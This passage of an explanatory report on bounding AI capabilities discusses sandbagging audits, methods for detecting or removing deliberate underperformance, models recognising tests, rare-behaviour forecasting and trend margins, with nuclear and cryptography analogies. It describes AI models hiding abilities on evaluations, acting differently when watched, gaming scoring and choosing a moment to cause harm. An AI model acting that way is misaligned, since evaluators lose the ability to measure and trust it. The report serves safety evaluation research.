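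| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded small model | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the blue team was right only about Oak, a sandbagger. It suspected all three benign models and wrote that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy. After training, it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak. Two out of five is slightly worse than tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

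Reading the models' answers for suspicious mistakes did not help with Cedar and produced many false alarms. Yew's mistakes looked deliberate because the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Changing the instructions was just as misleading, because benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task.

*Probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as frequent double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them.

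After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tried a method from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), which Dassanayake and colleagues had also recommended. The method makes small random changes to a model's parameters, which should make an honest model perform worse but may disrupt sandbagging and so raise a sandbagger's score. In the audit, the best score under noise averaged about 9% higher than the normal score when a model was sandbagging and about 4% higher when it was not. The results varied too much for such a small difference to identify a sandbagger reliably.

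The most effective method was to train the model on a single correct answer to a question from the test. After this training, Cedar scored above its known hidden ability every time. The blue team ran out of time before trying the method on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training on examples from other tests revealed Cedar's hidden ability but not Oak's, and training the models to stop refusing requests revealed neither.

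Even the best method caused false alarms. A single example raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, so the blue team kept accusing it of holding back. A single example also raised a small model's score on a reasoning test by 10 points, although the team knew that model was benign.

These false alarms matter less to evaluators who only want a capability bound, because they can use the higher score as their new s regardless of why it rose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples from the test itself and concentrate, for now, on removing sandbagging rather than detecting it. Detection remains useful because if a model has deliberately hidden one ability, evaluators have reason to distrust its other results.

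Oak also shows why the gain from training is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Its planted gap was 13 points, but training added about 35, presumably because the example also taught it something. An evaluator who assumed the model had been hiding the whole gain would have overestimated the gap almost threefold.

### When evaluators can't write the answers

Training on correct examples requires someone to produce them, which may be impossible if the model is more capable than its evaluators. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested whether a weaker model could supply the examples instead. They made a capable model sandbag, then tried to remove the behavior on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming problems.

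The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that the team that planted the sandbagging knew exactly how the other team would train the model and could prepare for it. The other team had ten verified answers. Training on a weaker model's examples recovered 85% to 94% of performance, but less when that model was much weaker. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problems. Ryd and colleagues reliably recovered the hidden performance by training on the examples first and then using reinforcement learning.

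Their result holds only if the model can't tell training from deployment. If it can, it may do its best work during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. This would be less of a problem for a capability bound, provided the evaluators record the high scores from training. But a developer who wants the model's best work on, say, safety research would not get it, and the training scores would wrongly suggest that they were getting it.

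Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) tried to recover hidden ability without training. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, they changed a model's internal activity while it was answering. This recovered most of the performance lost to planted sandbagging in 28 of 33 cases, with a median recovery of 96% across all 33, but it failed completely on another kind of planted sandbagging. The method also needed examples of the same model answering honestly, which evaluators might not have or might not recognise when testing a model that may really be sandbagging.

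### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that holds back only on tests has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well twelve models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use. A standard measure is how often a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, and guessing would score 50%. The four open-weight models scored 78% to 81%, and leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

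A model that can sort records on request may not notice tests while taking them. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, point out that asking a model whether it is in a test suggests that it is. They instead looked for internal signs of recognition in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Across four sets of deception tests, their probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set. The lowest figure was for a set of short descriptions that resembled real situations, so more realistic tests may be harder to recognise.

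*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects similar measurements for more recent models. Internal signs that the model recognized a test appeared on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and on 16% of a destructive-coding test. They appeared in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

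These figures limit g only if the model sandbags solely on problems that it recognises as tests, and researchers detect every case of recognition. A model that recognises 26% of the problems could then lose at most 26 points, so a score of 60 would mean an ability of at most 86. But researchers could have missed some cases, in which case the real share is higher than 26%. The model might also sandbag on a particular kind of task without considering whether it is in a test. Oak's planted behaviour, for instance, was specific to one kind of task.

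The measurements also have problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that probes may detect the format of a prompt rather than the model's recognition of a test. If most tests are multiple-choice and most real requests are not, a probe could tell them apart without detecting anything about the model's understanding. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

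A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the argument that a low score must be genuine because the model had no way to know when to underperform. Recognition is not evidence of sandbagging, since a model may notice a test and still do its best. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so recognising the tests may also explain part of the improvement.

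Evaluators can try to make the model believe it is in real use. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its score from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adjusting the model's internal activity recovered at most a quarter of the 43-point difference, but adding a line to the prompt suggesting real deployment recovered 83%. About 7 points still stayed hidden, even though the model was underperforming only because it had been instructed to.

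### Are planted cases good evidence?

Nearly all the evidence about closing the gap comes from models that researchers made to underperform. Taylor and colleagues raise the reasonable objection that natural sandbaggers might be different. Their red team trained the behaviour into the models directly, so the models didn't have to reason about whether, when and how to underperform. A natural sandbagger might have to, and its written reasoning might reveal its plan. It might also adapt when evaluators try to draw out its ability, which a trained habit can't do. Real cases could therefore be easier or harder to deal with, and nobody knows which.

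There are also narrower doubts, because both sandbaggers in the contest came from the same original model and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so they don't estimate how often any method would fail.

Researchers know the full gap between a model's measured and true ability only when they have trained the model to underperform. If an ordinary model improves by 10 points after training, nobody can tell whether the training brought out everything it can do, or whether it was deliberately holding back at all. Developers have reported some apparent sandbagging in models that nobody trained to do it, but these reports can't be used to measure how well a method works because the models' true ability is unknown.

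The reply is convincing for methods that fail, but much less so for methods that succeed. If reading a model's answers doesn't expose Cedar, evaluators can't rely on it to expose a model that may be working against them, even if it would catch clumsier sandbaggers. In the practice round, where the red team made little effort, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. By contrast, training on one example has passed every planted case in the audit, but this shows only that nothing so far contradicts it, as with an unfalsified controller.

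Planted cases also can't supply g, because researchers choose the size of the planted gap. A method that recovers 96% of it may leave half a point or ten points hidden in another model. Gaps that nobody planted are more informative about size. For example, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero where further training produced more than 20%. A developer that kept a record of such cases would know how far its earlier test scores had fallen short, but only relative to the best method it had tried since. The figure would therefore be a minimum, like the noise limits that engineers estimate from data.

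### What the official margins require

If evaluators can't measure the gap, they can add a *safety margin* to the measured limit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes this in its guidance for developers of the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act.

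The code addresses under-elicitation in two ways, one of which is to set requirements for the quality of tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. These methods must also match what people misusing the model could do, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools or further training. This requirement should raise s, but even the best available methods can miss a large gap.

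The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate, but the code gives no figure, and developers have to describe and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. Where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, the code invokes the precautionary principle, which supports a larger margin but doesn't specify how much larger.

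Guidance for developers' own frameworks is no more specific. METR (2025) published a template for such frameworks, based mainly on the code. A METR comparison of later versions lists "appropriate safety margins" and state-of-the-art elicitation among its requirements for evaluations, but also gives no number for the margins.

A single fixed margin would be hard to defend, because the gap depends on the test, the model and how hard evaluators tried to elicit its ability. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that companies mostly compare test results with capability thresholds, while the code asks them to estimate the risk itself. In the earlier example, with a score of 40 and a threshold of 50, evaluators could instead estimate the probability that the gap is 10 points or more. This is the probability that the bound fails, and it can go directly into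 the calculation of overall risk. Evaluators would still have to justify the estimate, but they would not have to treat a gap of 14 points as possible and one of 16 as impossible.

Without an agreed margin or an agreed way to estimate one, two developers could both score the same model at 40, and one could add 5 points and clear it while the other adds 15 and does not. Each can call its margin appropriate. A regulator who wanted to overrule the first would need evidence that models commonly score 10 or more points below their true ability on that kind of test.

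## Can limits be predicted from samples and trends?

A test score describes one model on one set of tasks. Operators may run that model millions of times, and the developer will probably replace it within months. Evaluators have to predict limits for those runs from a sample of the model's behaviour, and limits for its replacement from the trend across earlier models.

### No failures in 300 trials

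Suppose evaluators give a model 300 independent tasks drawn from its ordinary work, and it causes no harm in any of them. If it fails each task with probability p, the chance of a clean record over n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean trials, the failure rate is below about 1%.

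Even a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. The same arithmetic applies to abilities, so a model that fails at a task 300 times in a row might still succeed 1,000 times in 100,000 attempts.

For severe harms, operators may want no failures at all. To keep the chance of even one failure in 100,000 uses below 5%, the failure rate p must be below about one in two million, and the rule of three then requires roughly 5.8 million trials without a failure. At these confidence levels, a test needs about 58 times as many trials as the deployment has uses, which is impractical for a widely used model.

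### Learning from near misses

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, not how close the model came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a safe answer almost every time and a harmful one once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. They then use the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict the highest in a much larger one.

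In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is an estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is an estimate for one query in 100. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the climb continues. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for a common class of distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

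ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Fitting a and b to the ten highest scores and extending the line to S = 1/n gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

On this line, ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is one in 100 million and the highest is one in 10,000. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is 10⁻², or one in 100, and for the worst of 100,000 it is one in 10. An ordinary test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

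To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

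The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was under 0.02.

In another experiment, closer to the concerns of a control evaluation, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were wrong by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. They caution that a model's answers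 to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

These forecasts are best guesses, but a bound has to be an upper limit. In the main experiment, a limit set at the forecast would have been too low about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work, so evaluators would have to derive a margin from past forecast errors. They would also have to trust the trend far beyond the range the experiments tested, because the largest simulated deployment was 500,000 queries and a popular model answers billions.

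### When the model picks its moment

Both methods assume that deployment resembles the sample. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They changed only the number of queries, not the kind, and warn that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to the model.

The forecast assumes that risk rises gradually from one query to the next, and an untrusted model could break that assumption by itself. Suppose it misbehaves only when it can reach a company's real payment system, which happens once in 10,000 uses and never in a test. Running three million clean trials instead of three hundred would only give a more precise estimate of how rarely it misbehaves in tests. The trials would include no near misses to extrapolate from, because the probability of harm is practically zero for every test query and close to one when the model can reach the payment system.

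METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. If a model behaved well only on the alignment tests, the sample would show no bad behaviour, and forecasts based on it would be unreliable.

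Evaluators can partly fix this by sampling real use. If they pick 300 records at random after the work is done, the model can't predict which ones they will read. Finding no harm in those records puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harm in that period, provided the reviewers recognise harm when they see it. The result is weak evidence about the following month if the model will cause harm only once some later condition is met.

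The samples are also unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same circumstances. A thousand uses on one day may all fail or all succeed, and would then count as closer to one trial than to a thousand.

### From past models to the next one

To allow for drift in a plant, an engineer needs a limit on how fast it can change. The trend across earlier AI models offers an estimate of that limit for their successors. The simplest trend-based bound is

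bound = latest score + rate × time + margin

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that scores models on a single scale of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December. A line through those two scores rises by about one point a month and reaches 157.9 in early March 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, released then, scored 158.6, which was about three weeks ahead of the line but would have been within a margin of two points.

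That margin would be too small in general, because the scores are estimates. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, which is about four months of progress at that rate. The rate is also uncertain, and an error in it makes predictions less accurate the further ahead evaluators look. The rate may also change, which a line fitted to past scores doesn't account for.

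Evaluators should therefore estimate a trend's error from how well it would have predicted past models. For each past model, they can fit the trend to only the models before it and measure how far the forecast missed. They could then report, for example, that nine of the last ten models were within four months of the forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a similar check to choose between straight and curved trends, comparing how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

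Such a record is always short. Even if 13 models in a row had stayed within the margin, the formula behind the rule of three would only put the chance of a miss below about 21%. The real uncertainty is greater because successive models share methods, so they are not independent trials.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to use the industry's trend or the developer's own. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models caused the index to rise about twice as fast from the second half of 2024. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. A bound for Anthropic's next model would have been too high if based on the industry's trend in early 2025, and too low if based on Anthropic's own trend a year later.

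### Forecasts against the models of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). On the central estimates, a six-month margin would have covered GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview. A one-year margin would probably have covered both.

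The comparison depended on testing the right version with hard enough tests. An early development version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5, so evaluators who stopped there would have missed more than half of the jump. Scores on several older tests were also already near the maximum, which hid the difference between the two models until harder tests appeared. The problem extends beyond hacking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

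Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index measure how well a model exploits software flaws. Finding flaws is a separate ability, and there was no comparable test of it on which models could still improve. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the increase doesn't measure how much better the model was. A trend-based bound on how well a model exploits flaws therefore can't be used to set the limit on how well it finds them.

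According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Over six months, abilities would grow 1.7 times at the first rate and 2.4 times at the second. Evaluators relying on the November estimate would therefore have needed a margin of more than 40% just to cover the February revision.

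The largest break was in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At that rate, the loss would soon have fallen outside any margin that evaluators could have derived from the earlier scatter.

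A break in the loss need not mean an equal jump in what finished models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on the opposite case, in which OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

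Forecasters also disagree about what caused the break, and the next forecast depends on the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text. A commenter called gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the rate could fall again when the backlog is gone. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, the rate could keep rising. Evaluators who can't tell which explanation is right should base the next bound on the faster rate, because overestimating the rate would reduce usefulness rather than safety.

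In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI models can complete with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation from test results gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Everyday work may not show the most a model can do, so the true limit may lie between the extrapolation and the companies' figures. But evaluators who took the extrapolation as their bound might require safeguards against month-long plans by a model that can only complete a day's work.

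### How long a margin lasts

A margin on a trend has a lifetime. If an ability doubles every d months and the bound is m times the measured level, new models will reach the bound after

lifetime = d × log₂(m)

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research by comparing the computing power that models and human experts needed to reach a given result. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with about every 14 months before then. A twofold margin would therefore last about three months at the recent rate, down from more than a year at the earlier one.

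The choice of measure matters as much as the size of the margin. When Sherburn scored the same models by the quality of their final results instead of their efficiency, there was no break in the trend, and the doubling time was 14.6 months. The lifetimes in months are:

| Margin | Doubling every 1.7 months | Every 3.0 months | Every 5.0 months | Every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
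| Fourfold | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 29.2 |
| Tenfold | 5.6 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 48.5 |

Raising the margin from twofold to tenfold makes it last only 3.3 times as long. The interval on the doubling time matters more as the forecast gets longer. Growth over six months is fourfold at the central estimate, 2.3-fold at the slow end of the interval and 11.5-fold at the fast end.

The margin starts to run out when evaluators run the tests. If testing and review take two months, a three-month margin has one month left when operators begin to rely on it. The margin may also have to cover the elicitation gap. If the model's real ability is already 1.5 times what the tests measured, a twofold margin leaves room for only 1.33-fold growth, which takes about five weeks if ability doubles every three months.

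These lifetimes apply when developers carry a bound over from one model to the next. If a model keeps the same parameters, tools and computing time, its margin does not shrink over time, although users may discover abilities that the tests missed.

### How each kind of prediction fails

A clean sample can justify a limit on how often one particular model does something in circumstances like those of the sample. That limit holds until the model, its users or its access changes, which could be in a few hours or a year. A trend can justify a provisional capability bound for a model that doesn't exist yet, so developers can start building safeguards before they need them. That bound should lapse when the new model is ready for testing, because measuring the model itself gives better evidence than extrapolating from its predecessors.

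Errors in the two kinds of limit also show up at different times. If the evaluators' sample-based limit is one failure in 10,000 uses, five failures in the first 10,000 would be strong evidence against it, since a model at the limit would fail five or more times only about 0.4% of the time. But those failures would already have happened, and if the harm is severe, even one is too many. Undetected failures would provide no evidence. A trend-based bound can be disproved harmlessly, by a test before release. If the new model scores above the bound, the developer knows the bound is false and can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. A score below the bound is weaker evidence that the bound holds, because the model may be sandbagging.

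A score far below the forecast gives evaluators a reason to look for deliberate underperformance that they would not have from the score alone. Suppose the trend predicts 60, past forecasts have rarely missed by more than 5, and the new model scores 45. The model may be underperforming deliberately, but the training may also have gone badly or the tests may suit the model poorly. Pretraining loss could provide a second prediction from an earlier stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers at Anthropic can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It would be a coarse check on the finished model, though, since GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart at nearly the same loss.

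## How have other fields decided what an attacker can do?

Tests and forecasts give evaluators a range of abilities a model might have, and someone still has to decide where in that range to set the bound. Nuclear regulators, researchers who study attacks on image classifiers, and cryptographers have all had to assume limits on what opponents they couldn't examine could do, each on different grounds.

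### The attackers a nuclear plant must withstand

American nuclear power plants must be able to withstand an attack described in an official document, the *design basis threat*. It specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but the details are secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the first version in the late 1970s. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, and strengthened the threat again in April 2003 because of the September 11 attacks.

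The NRC doesn't claim that stronger attacks are impossible. A 1967 rule, made when officials worried that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida, exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC also holds that private guards can't reasonably be expected to stop every threat, and gives attacks from the air as an example.

In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 2003 revision. The NRC's threat analysts had started with intelligence on terrorist attacks around the world. For each weapon or tactic, they considered who had used it, how often, how easy it was to get, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They had considered a larger group but thought the authorities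 would be more likely to detect it before it could attack.

GAO called this process generally logical. Its concern was with what happened after January 2003, when the NRC sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, raised objections to three features of the threat:

| Feature | Industry's objection | Outcome in April 2003 |
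|---|---|---|
| Size of the vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely and easy to detect, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Staff reduced it to the size that the industry had proposed |
| Certain weapons | Some were too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy of the United States | Staff removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
| A violent insider | No cost-effective defence existed; equipment would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, and staff $5 million a year | The insider stayed in, but plants could reduce the likelihood of one by screening and monitoring employees |

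The staff had evidence for including the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The industry estimated that defending against another proposed weapon would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. That cost might be a good reason to leave the defence to somebody else, but it isn't evidence that terrorists would not use the weapon.

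GAO noted that NRC staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. It did not establish that the industry's objections caused the changes, but thought the process made the changes appear to reflect "what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against". It accepted that the commissioners could consider what private guards can do, but the commissioners had no explicit criteria for this and gave different reasons for the same vote. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable facilities, used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers in its own design basis threat, but included weapons that the NRC did not.

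NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. In its formal reply, the NRC said it "rejects any implication of arbitrariness", that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that their voting record explained their decisions well enough. It had asked for comments before finishing its analysis so that it could act quickly after September 11, and had since gone back to finishing the analysis before asking for comments.

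GAO later listed all its recommendations as implemented. A different branch of the NRC now first evaluates the industry's comments. For the recommendation on explicit criteria, GAO cited NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). This rule added cyberattacks and waterborne bombs, and clarified that an "enemy" attack is one that typically only a foreign military could carry out. GAO's entry includes no criterion for what private guards can reasonably handle.

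Public Citizen, an advocacy group, argued in court that this shouldn't determine the threat at all, and lost. According to ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals court let the NRC leave out air attacks, which Congress had told it only to "consider". The court reasoned that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection", Courthouse News reported.

### Guards who could count

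The design basis threat also limits how plants are tested. In a *force-on-force* exercise, a mock attack on a plant, the attackers can normally use only the numbers, weapons and tactics that the document allows. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself is therefore essentially limited to attacks similar to those the document describes.

In one exercise that GAO watched, attackers broke through the perimeter, and guards in outdoor posts covered the gap. Once the guards had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat contains, they left those posts and moved indoors, so one extra attacker could have walked through the gap. The plant's owner spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the plant passed a second inspection.

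In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading the mock attacks on plants by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will run the attacks while the NRC observes, although the NRC will still choose the target. It will also stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argued that owners know their plants better, which makes the attacks more realistic, and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), security inspections under the new approach need about half the resources they did before.

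In June, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site and let owners rely entirely on outside forces such as the police, if the commissioners approve. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC statement (2026) that the old rules reflected past threats and the new ones would focus on "credible risks". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists responded in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was simply to save owners money, and that police could arrive late and lack the training.

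Under the proposal, plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat. But owners would have more say in how they meet it, and from 2028 they would run the main test of whether they do. The public can't check the result, because both the threat and the test results are largely secret.

### A limit that is easy to measure

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered to make a machine-learning model go wrong. For example, faint noise added to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier report a dog. To test a defence, researchers have to decide how much the attacker may alter. The usual convention is a small mathematical distance. If x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and i runs over all the colour values in the image, a common form of the limit is

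|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, for every i

For one widely used collection of small photographs, ε is usually 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every value in the picture by up to 8. The classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right answer for every x′ within this limit. Control engineers would call the range of allowed x′ around each image a box-shaped uncertainty set.

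*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, argued that research on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. They argued that researchers who present a set of rules as relevant to security should give at least one convincing example of a real situation in which an attacker would face those rules. They considered an honest attempt at this, even a rough outline, the bare minimum.

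The distance limit struggles to meet that standard because it excludes some attacks that are easy in practice and allows others that are not. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign, which changes some colour values by far more than 8 steps. Even shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can break the limit, though few people would notice. But the limit allows an attacker to adjust every pixel independently, which a person with a sticker and a real sign can't do.

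The main argument for the convention is that it makes progress measurable. Researchers can compare two defences that use the same ε on the same images, and others can refute an exact claim about a defence. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. They defeated six completely and a seventh partly, within the limits each defence's inventors had set. Without those limits, the inventors could have replied that the attacks were unfair. The convention also works as a minimum standard, because a classifier that fails against changes too small to see is unlikely to cope with an attacker who has more freedom.

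By 2025, much of the field had moved on to language models, where the convention is hard to apply. Changing one letter, from "now" to "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call the small-change problem a toy problem on which progress was still slow. They argue that the newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism still seems right about security, but researchers who gave up the artificial limit also lost their means of catching false claims.

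### The best attack anyone has found

Cryptographers usually can't prove that a code is secure. They estimate how much work the best known attack would take and choose a key long enough to put that work out of reach. Suppose the best known attack on a key of k bits takes about 2^(ck) steps, where c is a number that depends on the attack. A designer who wants an attack to take at least 2^b steps, with a margin of m extra bits, needs

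k = (b + m) / c

If the best attack is to try every key, c is 1. With a target of 2^128 steps and a margin of 20 bits, the designer needs a 148-bit key. An attack that becomes a thousand times faster uses up about 10 bits of the margin, because 2^10 is about 1,000. But a new attack that halves c can break the same key in only 2^74 steps. The margin therefore protects far better against steady improvements in a known method than against a new method.

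Another kind of margin comes from repetition. Many ciphers scramble a message in a series of similar rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many the full cipher has to spare. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, has ten rounds in its 128-bit version, and many papers have attacked a seven-round version.

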